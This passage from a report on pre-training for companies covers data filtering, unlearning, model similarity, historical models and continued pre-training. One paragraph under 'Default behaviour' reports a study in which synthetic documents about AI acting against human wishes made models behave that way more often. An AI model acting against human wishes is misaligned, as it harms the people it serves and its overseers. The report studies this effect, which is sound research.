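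In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) trained a small classifier to label individual tokens, so that they could filter out parts of a document. A document filter has to keep or drop a whole article about growing vegetables, even if only one sentence is about food poisoning. Rathi and Radford tried to remove medicine while keeping the neighbouring subject of biology, in models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters trained on educational web pages. One version replaced the medical tokens with a blank marker, while another left the tokens in the input but did not train the model to predict them. For the same loss of performance in medicine, filtering tokens reduced performance in biology less than filtering documents did.

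To express the gap as lost compute, they took the filtered model's loss on medical text and estimated how much compute a model trained on unfiltered data would need to reach the same loss:

lost compute = compute used to train the filtered model / compute an unfiltered model needs for the same loss

With document filtering, the largest model predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with roughly 1/30 of the compute. With token removal, the equivalent was less than 1/7,000 of the compute. For both methods, this fraction shrank as model size grew.

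The figure of 7,000 is uncertain because the models in the study span about two orders of magnitude of compute, so the researchers had to extrapolate well below the smallest one. Loss also exaggerates the effect somewhat, because the filtered models were never trained to produce medical words. Still, these models scored near chance on questions from two sets of medical exams, while their biology scores fell only slightly and their scores in other subjects showed no noticeable drop.

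The factor of 30 is probably the better guide for a company. A developer that collects no medical documents will still collect medical sentences in news stories and recipes, and the difference between 30 and 7,000 suggests that models learn a lot from them. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, learned some basic French from occasional French phrases in English documents. A commercial base model trained on the public web is unlikely to perform as badly on any well-known subject as these filtered models did on medicine.

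Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, found the same widening gap in models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters. They suggest that small models improve on any subject mainly by learning general features of language, which a filtered model can learn from other text, while larger models gain more from material specific to the subject. In a blog post, however, they note that the larger filtered models were still better at the removed subject than the smaller ones.

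### What it takes to catch up

Unlearning methods alter a trained model so that it does badly on a chosen subject. If the ability returns after very little further training, the model probably still had it in latent form. Comparing unlearned models with models trained without data on the subject therefore helps to distinguish bringing out an existing ability from adding a new one. This distinction is hard to make by counting successful attempts.

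*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) compared unlearning with data filtering in 254-million-parameter models trained on the English Wikipedia. A model trained on all the articles and then made to unlearn biology needed 13 million tokens of biology text to match the original model's loss, while models trained without the biology articles needed 85 to 92 million. Other studies also found that filtered models take longer to catch up than unlearned ones.

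| Study | What the model never learned | Data needed, compared with an unlearned model |
|---|---|---|
| Rathi and Radford | Medicine (documents filtered) | 1.5 times |
| Rathi and Radford | Medicine (tokens removed) | 13 times |
| Shilov and colleagues | Biology | about 7 times |
| Marosi and Antal | Replies to check in chess | 5 to 20 times |

The filtered models clearly lacked something that the unlearned ones still had, but they caught up with later training. Biology made up 3.7 per cent of the 3.7 billion tokens in the Wikipedia experiment, or about 137 million tokens. The filtered models matched the original model's loss after training on fewer biology tokens than that, presumably because they already had a good grasp of English and related subjects. This is strong evidence against the ability claim for this kind of knowledge, at least for a small model.

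Marosi and Antal examined how the amount of data needed to catch up changes as a model improves. In one experiment, they trained 7-billion-parameter models on web text that included the names of capital cities, but did not train the models to predict those names. They then restored the names as prediction targets at six points during training and measured how much data the models needed to reach a set standard. Neither of the two models reached it from any of the three earliest points. They needed 11 to 22 per cent of the tokens that a new model would need when starting from the next two points, and only 1.1 and 1.8 per cent when starting from the last.

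By then the models might have been learning any new fact faster, so Marosi and Antal also tried to teach one of them a scrambled list that paired each country with the wrong capital. Starting from the last point, the model needed 12 times as many tokens to learn the scrambled list as the true one, compared with 1.3 times for a model starting from scratch. The model had apparently already learned a lot about the true pairs from the rest of the text. This makes capitals an easy case, and a company should not expect the same reduction in tokens for internal product codes that have never appeared on the web.

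A test with Rust, a programming language, is closer to a company's situation. Marosi and Antal trained a 7-billion-parameter model on data with 3 per cent of the usual amount of Rust, then continued training it on the unfiltered data. Its accuracy at predicting Rust terms began at 52 per cent, compared with 76 per cent for a model trained on unfiltered data from the start. It closed half of that gap with 2.1 per cent of the tokens that the other model had needed to reach the same accuracy.

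The filtered model took longer to learn to write working code. At first, 18 per cent of its Rust functions compiled, compared with 45 per cent for the unfiltered model. After extra training equal to 13 per cent of the model's original training tokens, 37 per cent of the filtered model's functions compiled, compared with 41 per cent for the unfiltered model. That amount of extra training is, as a share of the original, more than 200 times what O'Brien and colleagues tested, which probably explains much of the difference between the two results. Rust also has a lot in common with other programming languages, so a subject less related to the rest of the training data might take longer to learn.

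When a subject is filtered out of the training data, larger models fall further behind models of the same size trained on unfiltered data, but they need proportionally less training to catch up. Rathi and Radford found both trends with medicine. The two are compatible because a stronger model gains more from specialist text, whether it gets that text during its original pre-training or later. This favours a company that continues pre-training a strong downloaded model on specialist text over one that pre-trains its own weaker model with that text included.

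### A subject in a removable module

A developer that used filtering to make several versions of a model, each lacking knowledge of a different subject, would have to pre-train each version separately. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* calls filtering "a blunt instrument" for this reason. Roland and colleagues, working with Anthropic, developed an alternative called gradient-routed auxiliary modules, or GRAM. It adds a small group of neurons for each sensitive subject to every layer of the model. Text on virology always updates the virology module but updates the rest of the model only some of the time, so most virology-specific knowledge ends up in the module. Deleting the module removes most of that knowledge.

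The researchers scored each model by how far through training an ordinary model was when it reached the same loss. A score of 1 means the model matches the finished ordinary model, and 0.5 means it matches that model halfway through training. In a small test on children's stories, a model trained without stories about deadlines scored 0.65 on those stories, and a GRAM model with the relevant module deleted scored 0.61. On the other stories, they scored 0.96 and 0.94. A model can therefore score fairly well on a topic it never trained on if that topic resembles the rest of its training data.

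A more realistic test used models with 800 million parameters, trained on 16 billion tokens of general text and about 40 million on each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Deleting a module worked about as well as filtering, and one training run gave 16 combinations of subjects. When half the data had no subject labels, GRAM removed the subjects better than filtering, scoring 0.60 on them compared with 0.85 for filtering. Filtering had to treat the unlabelled text as general text, so the filtered model still learned the subjects from it. Anthropic has not used GRAM in any production model.

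In one comparison from this study, the researchers pre-trained a model without any of the four subjects, froze it, and then trained a small set of added parameters (an adapter) on each subject. On that subject, the adapted model did at least as well as a model that had the same text mixed in from the start. Experiments on reasoning data have mostly lacked this comparison, and here it counts against the claim that leaving a subject out of pre-training limits what later training can achieve.

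The result may not hold for larger amounts of data. The adapters were trained on only about 40 million tokens per subject, and Roland and colleagues warn that the methods' results may diverge when specialist text makes up more of the total. They measured only loss and did no post-training. Using several adapters at once also made the model worse at every subject, which did not happen with GRAM's modules. A company that needs one speciality could reasonably start with an adapter, but one that needs several would have to test the adapters together.

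### What filtered models can still do

A filtered model can use information about the removed subject if someone puts it in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 multiple-choice questions based on abstracts of biology papers. Without the abstracts, the filtered models scored close to chance. With the right abstract in the prompt, they did nearly as well as the unfiltered model. This again favours retrieval for a company that mainly needs facts. However, the researchers designed the questions to be trivial for a non-expert who had the abstract, so the test does not show how the models would handle problems that need expert judgement.

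Models can also infer some of what the filter removed. Marosi and Antal trained chess models only on games in which no check ever occurred, then tested them on positions with the king in check. The models often failed to distinguish legal moves from illegal ones. When the researchers ruled out the illegal moves, the models gave the highest probability to the move actually played in 65 to 68 per cent of games, compared with 68 to 71 per cent for models trained on ordinary games.

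Language models can make similar inferences from text. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) describes earlier work by Treutlein and colleagues, in which models fine-tuned on scattered clues about a concept worked out what it was, though no single clue was enough. A capable model may therefore be able to reconstruct a fact even if every direct statement of it is removed from the training data. A company's proprietary data may also be less distinctive than it looks if public sources contain most of the clues.

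Filtering training data changes a model's general behaviour less reliably than its knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues cite studies in which removing toxic text did not consistently make models safer, and sometimes made them easier to manipulate. They suspect that filtering works best on precise knowledge that comes from a small share of documents. If so, a company's own pre-training data would matter more for what its model knows than for its tone or behaviour, which post-training can shape more cheaply.

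All of these experiments used models far smaller than the leading commercial ones, except perhaps Anthropic's, whose size the company describes only as medium. The largest of the others had about 7 billion parameters, and O'Brien and colleagues say their models were not competitive with other open models of that size. Rathi and Radford warn that the widening gap could reverse in much larger models, which might learn a subject from the few examples a filter misses. Several large developers say they filter hazardous material, but O'Brien and colleagues found none that had published precise details of what it removed or how it measured the effect.

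## Whether separately trained models differ

In filtering experiments, models differ because researchers deliberately removed a subject from the training data. A company that pre-trains its own model usually hopes it will differ from other models, but plans the difference less precisely. The case for pre-training assumes that a separate run will produce a distinctive model, and this assumption can be tested.

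Benchmark scores are not enough for the test. As Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, point out, two models that each get half the questions right may fail on completely different questions. They may also fail on the same ones. "Distinctive" is easier to measure as four separate properties:

| What may differ | How to measure it |
|---|---|
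| Errors | How often two models give the same wrong answer |
| Open answers | How similar their answers are when many good answers exist |
| Knowledge | Which facts one model can recall and the other cannot |
| Default behaviour | What each model does when the prompt leaves the choice open |

Two separately trained models will always differ a little, but the difference matters to a company only if it is larger than the difference between two fine-tuned versions of the same downloaded model.

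### The same wrong answers

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often two models choose the same wrong option on multiple-choice questions that both get wrong. The data come from two public leaderboards, Stanford's HELM and one run by Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models.

| Leaderboard | Models | Same wrong answer | Expected if models chose at random |
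|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 42% | 13% |

On Helm, the share of errors two models had in common depended more on their accuracy than on who had made them. Two models of average accuracy from different companies shared about 60 per cent of their errors. For two models that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average, the regression coefficients imply about 74 per cent (0.602 + 0.055 + 0.054 + 0.026). Coming from the same company added two percentage points. On Hugging Face, having the same company added seven or eight points, and so did having the same architecture.

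Separate training seems to make some difference. Two Meta models, one of which adds vision to a closely related text model, gave the same answer on 97 per cent of the questions they both got wrong. That is well above 74 per cent, but it is an extreme case, because adding vision may hardly change how a model answers written questions. A Google model and one from Writer, a company that sells AI to businesses, agreed on 99.87 per cent. Kim and colleagues know of no publicly stated link between those two, so outsiders may not be able to tell which models were trained separately.

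Random choice is a weak baseline, however, because people who write multiple-choice tests try to make some wrong options tempting, and a person who did not know the answer would probably pick those too. Mistakes in the answer key also inflate the figure, because two models that both give the correct answer then count as sharing an error. This would affect the strongest models most, since they make few real errors, and it could explain part of the trend with accuracy.

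Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions, a task with no plausible wrong answers to choose from. The differences between model and human ratings correlated at about 0.65 between pairs of models. But both models' differences are measured from the same human rating, so a human's misjudgment of a résumé would also make them correlate.

Goel and colleagues developed a measure that allows for accuracy more carefully:

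similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Observed agreement is the probability that two models give the same answer if each picks an option according to its own probabilities. Chance agreement is the probability that two models of the same accuracy would give the same answer if their errors were unrelated. If two models are each right on 80 per cent of four-option questions, by chance both would be right on 64 per cent and choose the same wrong option on 1.3 per cent (0.2 × 0.2 / 3), for a chance agreement of 65.3 per cent. If they actually agree on 80 per cent, their similarity is (0.80 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653), or about 0.42. A score of 0 means they agree no more than they would if their errors were unrelated.

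Among 130 models tested on two difficult benchmarks, the more accurate models made more similar mistakes. Each model was compared only with models of similar accuracy from other developers. The difficulty of the questions did not explain the trend, since similarity was only slightly higher on the hardest ones.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found a similar pattern in a specialised field. Models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent. If the errors had been independent, a vote among models that are usually right would almost certainly have beaten every one of them. However, on 98.4 per cent of the questions, at least one model was right. Some of those correct answers must have been lucky guesses,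 but the models had not all learned exactly the same law.

### Similar answers to open questions

Good models tend to give the same answers to factual questions, so requests with no correct answer leave more room for them to differ. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 25 models 100 such requests, based on real chatbot conversations, and collected 50 answers to each request from every model. They measured how similar the answers were by comparing their embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning. Answers to the same request from two different models had an average similarity of 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair, compared with 0.1 to 0.2 for answers to unrelated requests.

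Some of the overlap was word for word. DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o both produced the phrases "Elevate your iPhone with our" and "with bold, eye-catching" when asked to describe a range of phone cases.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that unrelated requests are the wrong comparison, because any two answers to the same request share a topic and much of their vocabulary. They therefore measured pairs of answers that used different ideas for the same request, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Even these pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, close to the lower end of Jiang and colleagues' range.

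Some excess similarity remained. In one of the original tests, 61 per cent of pairs scored above 0.8, compared with 20 to 32 per cent of pairs with different ideas. But the original pairs were repeated answers from the same model, so the excess is stronger evidence that each model repeats itself than that different models are alike.

The content of the answers is better evidence. Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 newer models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and 80.5 per cent of the answers compared it to a river. So did 90.2 per cent of the answers that Jiang and colleagues had collected from 43 open-weight models. Time drew some of the least varied answers of the 12 topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tried, so this example favours the view that models are alike.

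People have also compared time to a river since antiquity, and neither study measured how often they do so now. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot to find out, but suspected that AI had written most of the responses. Kim and colleagues cite some evidence from Wenger and Kenett (2025), who found that models' answers on creative tasks resemble one another much more than people's do.

A company that wants less predictable writing has cheaper options than pre-training a new model, such as changing the prompt. Across the 12 topics, the most common idea made up 48 per cent of the answers that could be classified. With the most effective prompts, such as one describing a poet known for startling imagery, that share fell to about 35 per cent. But the number of different ideas did not rise significantly, and more answers were hard to classify.

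### Where the similarity comes from

Shared web text, training on other models' outputs and similar post-training could all make models alike. Jiang and colleagues do not identify the cause, and nobody has yet worked out how much each factor contributes.

Shared web text is the most obvious explanation for why separately trained models are similar, since Kandpal and colleagues found that separately assembled corpora cover nearly the same facts. Goel and colleagues found that base models, as well as post-trained ones, become more alike as they become more accurate. Post-training cannot explain this trend in base models, but shared text is not the only other possible explanation. Models that learn more about the same world should agree more, whatever text they are trained on.

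The trend was steeper among models tuned to follow instructions, which suggests that post-training adds to the similarity. Goel and colleagues think this is probably because developers use similar instruction datasets. Kim and colleagues cite related work by Wu and colleagues (2024), who found that a model wrote less varied code than the code it had trained on, and that training on human preferences reduced the variety further. Changing the architecture did not reduce the similarity between models much. A model built on Mamba, an alternative to the standard Transformer, was still quite similar to Transformers of about the same accuracy.

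Another experiment by Goel and colleagues shows how training on outputs can make models more alike. They fine-tuned small models on the correct answers to two-choice questions, had them label new questions, and trained larger models on those labels. On test questions that the small model got right but a larger model trained on correct answers would have got wrong, the larger models trained on the small models' labels were right 42 per cent of the time. On questions that both of the other models would have got wrong, they were right about 12 per cent of the time. The larger models had evidently picked up some of the small models' knowledge. The same could happen on a much larger scale when a developer trains on text from a rival's model, or on web pages that such a model wrote.

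If separately trained models are similar because of their post-training, a company does not need a new base model to get a different result, because it can change the post-training of a downloaded one. If they are similar because they were trained on the same web text, the similarity is harder to remove, but pre-training a new model on that text would not remove it either. The similarity is therefore a reason not to pre-train on the usual data. It has little bearing on whether a company should pre-train if it has a large body of text that other developers lack.

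### Models that stop in 1930

The clearest examples of unusual pre-training data are historical models, which learn only from text published before a chosen date. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a model with 13 billion parameters trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931, including books, newspapers, patents and court cases. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes TypewriterLM, a model with 7 billion parameters trained on 54 billion tokens, almost all from books in Harvard's library. A team of economic historians made Ranke-4B, a family of models with cut-offs from 1913 to 1946. Each was trained on 80 billion tokens, according to *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), which introduces similar models for Polish.

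Levine and colleagues also trained a "modern twin" of talkie on web text, with the same architecture and amount of compute. This is close to an ideal test of what data alone contributes. The two models performed similarly on basic language understanding and numeracy, but talkie did worse on knowledge. Removing questions that would have made no sense in 1930 roughly halved the gap.

Poor scanning probably explains part of the rest. In a separate test, Levine and colleagues found that, for a given amount of compute, models trained on text from conventional scanning software reached only 30 per cent of the performance of models trained on human transcriptions. Simple cleaning of the scanned text raised this to 70 per cent. A company with decades of paper records would face the same problem.

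The historical models can do a little that their training data never covered. Given some Python functions as examples and 100 attempts at each problem, they solved a few programming tasks, even though their data ends decades before Python existed. Every correct solution was either a single line or a small change to one of the examples. In the best solution, talkie changed a plus sign to a minus sign to turn a function that encodes a message into one that decodes it. The web-trained models did far better, and the historical models improve only slowly with size.

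Luo and colleagues tested how much a text's style matters. They used a benchmark in which a model chooses the most sensible way to continue a passage, and guessing would score 25 per cent. They kept only the passages about timeless activities such as cooking and fishing, and had a modern model rewrite some of them in older prose.

| Model | Latest training text | Modern wording | Older wording |
|---|---|---|---|
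| Qwen3-4B | 2025 | 66.2% | 54.0% |
| GPT-2 XL | 2019 | 48.2% | 41.2% |
| talkie | 1930 | 51.2% | 52.3% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 36.2% | 40.0% |

With older wording, talkie trailed Qwen3-4B by less than 2 points, down from 15. The historical data clearly produced a model with different strengths, but Qwen3-4B, with less than a third of talkie's parameters, was still slightly ahead on the prose that should have suited talkie best.

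### Checking for later text

A historical model is useful only if later text has not leaked into its training data. Researchers check this partly by measuring how surprising a model finds descriptions of dated events. They use the same loss as in pre-training, converted so that models with different tokenisers can be compared:

bits per byte = total loss on the description / (ln 2 × length in bytes)

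For talkie and TypewriterLM, surprise rises around the cut-off and stays higher afterwards. Surprise stays roughly flat for Llama 3.1 8B, a modern model whose training data covers all the events.

Luo and colleagues also asked the models to explain events and give the year of each. The version of talkie trained for conversation gave the right year and correct details for 34.5 per cent of events before its cut-off, and for almost none after it. TypewriterLM scored at most 6.2 per cent before its cut-off and 0.1 per cent after. Because TypewriterLM recalls so little from before its cut-off, its low score afterwards is weak evidence that its training data is free of later text.

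Both models can produce some facts from after their cutoff dates. Talkie can name Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and can give some facts about the United Nations and the division of Germany. Luo and colleagues traced two of TypewriterLM's leaks, about the founding of Czechoslovakia and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, to periodicals that the library had catalogued by the year the series began. Developers can therefore fail to exclude material even when they set out to, so a company that trains its own base model in order to vouch for its data may still be wrong about what the data contains.

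### Asking a modern model to play the part

In *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025), Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens tested whether a modern model could be made to write as if it were 1913, which would cost far less than training a new one. Giving the model examples of period prose did not make its output match the style of the period. Fine-tuning on a few hundred examples worked much better and fooled an automated judge, but human readers could still tell the results from real historical text. They tentatively concluded that reliable simulation may require pre-training on period prose.

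Their later benchmark, *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), complicates this conclusion. It tests how well models represent English-language settings from 1831 to 1930. Models pre-trained only on historical text came first when scored on the probability they assigned to the right answers, but commercial models did better when the models had to write answers themselves. No model was fully convincing, but the historical models seem to capture more accurately what belongs in the period, while lacking the general ability to make full use of it.

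Knowledge is a more serious obstacle than style, because a modern model retains what it learned about how events turned out. *Lüshi-1840* (2026), which describes a model of classical Chinese, makes this point about MonadGPT, a modern model that was fine-tuned to seem historical but has no real knowledge cut-off. In finance, an investor may test a model on old news to see whether it could have predicted share prices, but its training data may already include what happened next. *Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Understand Chronology?* (2025) cites evidence that this can bias results even when the prompt is designed to prevent it.

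*DatedGPT* (2026) avoids the problem by training a new model for each year, on about 100 billion tokens each. It used the models to score financial headlines and found that knowledge of later events inflated a model's apparent ability to predict share returns. This is one of the strongest cases for pre-training from scratch, because the product depends on the model not knowing about later events, which neither fine-tuning nor retrieval can guarantee.

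Few companies need a model trained without anything written since 1930. Most would mix their own documents into ordinary web text, which is a much milder change. The historical models show that extreme data produces an unmistakably different model, but not how much unusual text a mixture needs before the difference is noticeable. There is also a lot of historical text to train on. Levine and colleagues, who can draw on the holdings of major libraries, estimate that they could collect more than a trillion tokens, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT.

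### Default behaviour

A company may also want its model to behave differently by default, and pre-training has some influence on this. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, pre-trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on varying amounts of text about how AI systems behave. Adding synthetic documents about AI acting against human wishes made the models behave that way more often. Adding documents about well-behaved AI lowered their misalignment score from 45 to 9 per cent. Post-training weakened these effects but did not remove them.

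Post-training seems to matter more for manner and style. Levine and colleagues tried to keep modern habits out of talkie by fine-tuning it on etiquette manuals, cookbooks and letter-writing guides, then used a modern Claude model to judge its answers during preference training. After this stage, an earlier version with 7 billion parameters wrote in listicles, although its pre-training text was supposed to end in 1930. If a modern judge can do that to a model trained on old books, a company's own base model could easily lose much of its character when given the same post-training as everyone else's.

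Luo and colleagues took stricter precautions with TypewriterLM. Every answer in its fine-tuning data could use only words from the historical passage it was based on, plus a short list of common function words. A company that wants a particular voice could take similar care with a downloaded model. It could also write its own documents about how the model should behave, as Tice and colleagues did, and try adding them through continued pre-training before paying for a new training run.

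## Continued pre-training and early mixing of specialist data: methods and costs

A company with its own documents has several options between fine-tuning a finished model and pre-training a new one on general text. It can resume next-token training on a downloaded model, join another developer's pre-training run before it ends, or pre-train a model with specialist text mixed into ordinary web text. The options differ mainly in how many tokens the company pays for. The table gives rough costs for a 10-billion-parameter model, using the same chip speeds and rental price as the earlier cost comparison.

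| Option | Training tokens | Chip rental |
|---|---|---|
| Continued pre-training on a small corpus, rewritten many times | 1 billion | about $100–220 |
| Continued pre-training on a large specialist corpus | 100 billion | about $10,000–22,000 |
| Joining a pre-training run for its last tenth | 1 trillion | about $100,000–220,000 |
| A new model with specialist text mixed in | 10 trillion | about $1.0–2.2 million |

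For the cheapest option, collecting and rewriting the text probably costs more than the training itself.

### Choosing a base model: Composer 2

Before building its coding model, Composer 2, Cursor compared three open-weight models. It tested their programming knowledge with questions taken from cases where its earlier models had needed to read library code or search the web. It also asked each model to reconstruct a file after a long series of edits, and measured each model's total loss on Cursor's codebase, which is private and so unlikely to have been in the models' training data.

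| Model | Programming knowledge | Error in reconstructed files | Total loss on Cursor's code |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 68.9% | 66 | 11.75 million |
| Kimi K2.5 | 83.2% | 86 | 13.81 million |
| GLM-5 | 79.2% | 92 | 14.11 million |

When choosing a base model, Cursor ignored coding-agent benchmarks because reinforcement learning can change those scores drastically. It chose Kimi K2.5, which has 1.04 trillion parameters but uses only 32 billion for each token. Kimi K2.5 came first only on knowledge, but Cursor also cites its efficiency on the company's own systems.

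DeepSeek V3.2 had the lowest loss on Cursor's code, and Cursor's side experiment had linked lower loss to better results from reinforcement learning. But that experiment compared versions of a single model, so the link may not hold between models from different developers.

Cursor then trained Kimi K2.5 in three phases before reinforcement learning:

- The longest phase used a large mix of mostly code, in sequences of 32,000 tokens.
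- A shorter phase extended the sequences to 256,000 tokens.
- A brief round of supervised fine-tuning covered selected coding tasks.

Kimi K2.5 had already trained on a lot of code, but its loss on Cursor's codebase still fell steadily with the logarithm of the amount of further training. After reinforcement learning, Composer 2 scored 61.3 on Cursor's own benchmark, compared with 36.0 for Kimi K2.5. Cursor does not say how much of that gain came from continued pre-training, how many tokens that stage used, or what share of the data was general text.

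### Restarting the learning rate

Developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end of pre-training, so anyone who resumes training has to decide whether to raise it again. A low rate protects the model's existing skills, but the model learns little from the new text.

Ibrahim, Thérien and colleagues (2024), in *Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models*, tested continued pre-training on models with 405 million and 10 billion parameters. They pre-trained each model on one large English corpus and then continued on another. With the smaller model, they also tried German as the second corpus. When they switched corpora, they raised the learning rate back to about its original peak, lowered it again during the new training, and mixed in some of the old data. The resulting models matched models trained from scratch on both corpora together in final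 loss and average benchmark score, and updating them took far less compute than retraining.

This is strong evidence that a company can add a new body of text to an existing model without retraining it from scratch. However, the new corpora contained hundreds of billions of tokens, and few companies own that much text. For other cases, Ibrahim and colleagues advise a lower peak learning rate to limit forgetting or a higher one to learn more of the new material.

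Starting before the original developer has lowered the learning rate may work better still. In *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, Kotha and Liang (2026) trained models with 150 million parameters on 4 billion tokens, with only 4 million distinct tokens from a target subject such as mathematics or code. They either fine-tuned a finished model on the target text or introduced the same text during the final fall in the learning rate, without a restart. Introducing it during the fall worked as well as fine-tuning would have done with 2.8 to 9.9 times as much target text, depending on the subject. Kotha and Liang therefore ask developers to release the checkpoint from just before that fall.

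*Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* supports their request. Its 8-billion-parameter model trained at a constant learning rate had a higher pre-training loss than the others, but after fine-tuning it scored 1.1 points more than the best of them. At 1 billion parameters, the advantage was only 0.3 points.

### Forgetting and replay

Training on new text can make a model worse at things it could do before, which researchers call forgetting. The usual remedy is replay, which mixes general text into the specialist training. If p is the share of general text, training minimises:

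loss = (1 − p) × loss on specialist text + p × loss on general text

*Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection* (2025) describes the general-text term as a regulariser, a penalty that limits overfitting and how far the model moves from its starting point.

Developers have used very different values of p. *ShopX* (2026), which describes a model for shopping assistants, used about 70 billion tokens of shopping data and 35 billion of general text. Ibrahim and colleagues used much less replay for a second English corpus than for German. They also report the share DeepSeek used when it trained its V2 model further on code.

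| Model | New text | Share of replay |
|---|---|---|
| 405-million-parameter test model | More English | 5% |
| 405-million-parameter test model | German | 25% |
| DeepSeek-V2, continued for coding | 6 trillion tokens in total | 30% |
| ShopX | Shopping data | 33% |

A company cannot safely copy one of these figures. *Beyond Data Schedule* (2026) notes that the best mixture may change with model size or training budget, and that how much a model forgets depends on how it is trained. Ibrahim and colleagues found that differences between replay shares appear very early in training, so a company can compare several shares in short trial runs.

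A fixed share also spends compute on skills that were never at risk. Thede, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Replay on Demand*, adjusted the mixture during training by giving each candidate text a score:

score of a general text = current loss − loss before continued pre-training

score of a specialist text = current loss − loss of a model already trained on the specialist data

At each step, the model trains on the highest-scoring half of the candidate texts. At the start, general texts score zero because the model has not yet forgotten anything, so specialist texts fill the batch. Later batches include general texts, mostly from subjects where the model has become worse.

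The researchers tried this on legal and German text. A 12-billion-parameter model from Nvidia's Nemotron family, trained on legal text with a fixed replay share of 10 per cent, lost 6.7 points on general benchmarks. With the adaptive method, the model learned the legal text equally well and lost 4.9 points. The adaptive method needs extra compute, however, to train the specialist reference model and to score twice as many texts as it uses.

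Thede and colleagues had Nemotron's original pre-training data, but a company that downloads a model usually has to replay substitute data. When they used the Nemotron data to protect Qwen3.5-9B, an Alibaba model whose data is unpublished, the adaptive method reduced forgetting on general benchmarks by 60 per cent compared with no replay. Its advantage over fixed replay was smaller than with Nemotron, probably because the substitute text matched Qwen's skills less well. Continued pre-training is therefore still possible without the original data, but harder.

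More surprisingly, replay can improve the specialist skill itself. In Kotha and Liang's small models, fine-tuning with replay worked as well as fine-tuning without it on up to 1.87 times as much target text. When they trained Llama 3.1 8B on 200 million tokens of Basque, adding general text improved its accuracy on Basque questions by 2 per cent. The benefit disappeared in the small models when most of the target text had already appeared in pre-training, so replay seems most useful for subjects that are rare in the base model's pre-training data.

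### Rewriting a small corpus

Many companies have only a few million tokens of documents. *Synthetic continued pretraining* (Yang, Band and colleagues, 2024) studied this situation with 265 articles and short books totaling 1.3 million tokens. It tested Llama 3 8B on multiple-choice questions about the texts, which the model could not consult while answering. Continued pre-training on the original texts made its answers worse, perhaps because the texts were a narrow sample of English and stated each fact in too few ways.

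Yang and colleagues then used GPT-4 Turbo to write a larger corpus. For each document, the model listed the important people, places and concepts, then wrote about how pairs and groups of three were related. This produced 455 million tokens, about 350 times the original amount. They trained Llama 3 8B on this corpus for two passes, mixing in some general text for replay.

| Model | Without the documents | With the documents available |
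|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 39.5% | 60.4% |
| Llama 3 8B, trained on the synthetic corpus | 56.2% | 62.6% |
| GPT-4 | 51.3% | 86.1% |

The Llama models had to search for the relevant passages, while GPT-4 received the right article. Training on the synthetic corpus gave Llama about 80 per cent of the improvement that retrieval did, and combining the two worked better than either alone. Training on simple paraphrases of the documents helped much less.

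The trained Llama model also beat GPT-4 when neither had the documents, so it must have learned more of the corpus than GPT-4 already remembered. But GPT-4 with the right article did far better than every Llama version. A company that can supply its documents to a large model may therefore gain little from training a small model on them.

Rewriting adds no facts that the documents lack. Yang and colleagues explain the gain with a simple model in which knowledge is a network of links. If one passage connects A with B and another connects B with C, a synthetic text can state the connection between A and C directly. After t synthetic texts, the share of all possible links that the model knows is roughly:

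accuracy = p + C × (1 − Σ μ(k) × (1 − a(k))^t)

Here p is the share of links that the original documents state, and C is the further share that a reader could work out from them. The sum covers different kinds of link, where μ(k) is the proportion of kind k and a(k) is the chance that a new text supplies a given link of that kind. Accuracy rises quickly at first, then more slowly, and finally approaches p + C. A curve of this form closely fitted the measured scores up to 455 million tokens.

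Gains from synthetic text can stop early. *Synthetic Mixed Training* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared four ways of generating synthetic text from the same articles, using up to 700 million tokens. All four levelled off below retrieval, with a relative gap of 4.6 per cent. Training on an equal mixture of synthetic documents and synthetic questions with explained answers continued to improve results, which finished 2.6 per cent ahead of retrieval. Writing each document to help answer a particular question increased the lead to 4.4 per cent.

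Even questions about unrelated medical records helped, which suggests that the questions teach the model how to recall facts, as they did in the biography experiments. Across two models and three benchmarks, the full method beat retrieval in five of six cases. Combining the two gave scores 9.1 per cent higher than retrieval alone.

Both studies needed a very large amount of synthetic text. *SPA* (2026), which proposes a simpler method, found that the five samples per passage used in an earlier study were too few. Larger models need less synthetic text. Han, Kim and colleagues estimate that a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model would need 102 times the original number of tokens to match retrieval, while the 1.7-billion-parameter version would need 813 times. Changes to the documents also require generating new text and training again, so the method suits a stable archive better than a frequently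 updated price list.

### Mixing specialist text in from the start

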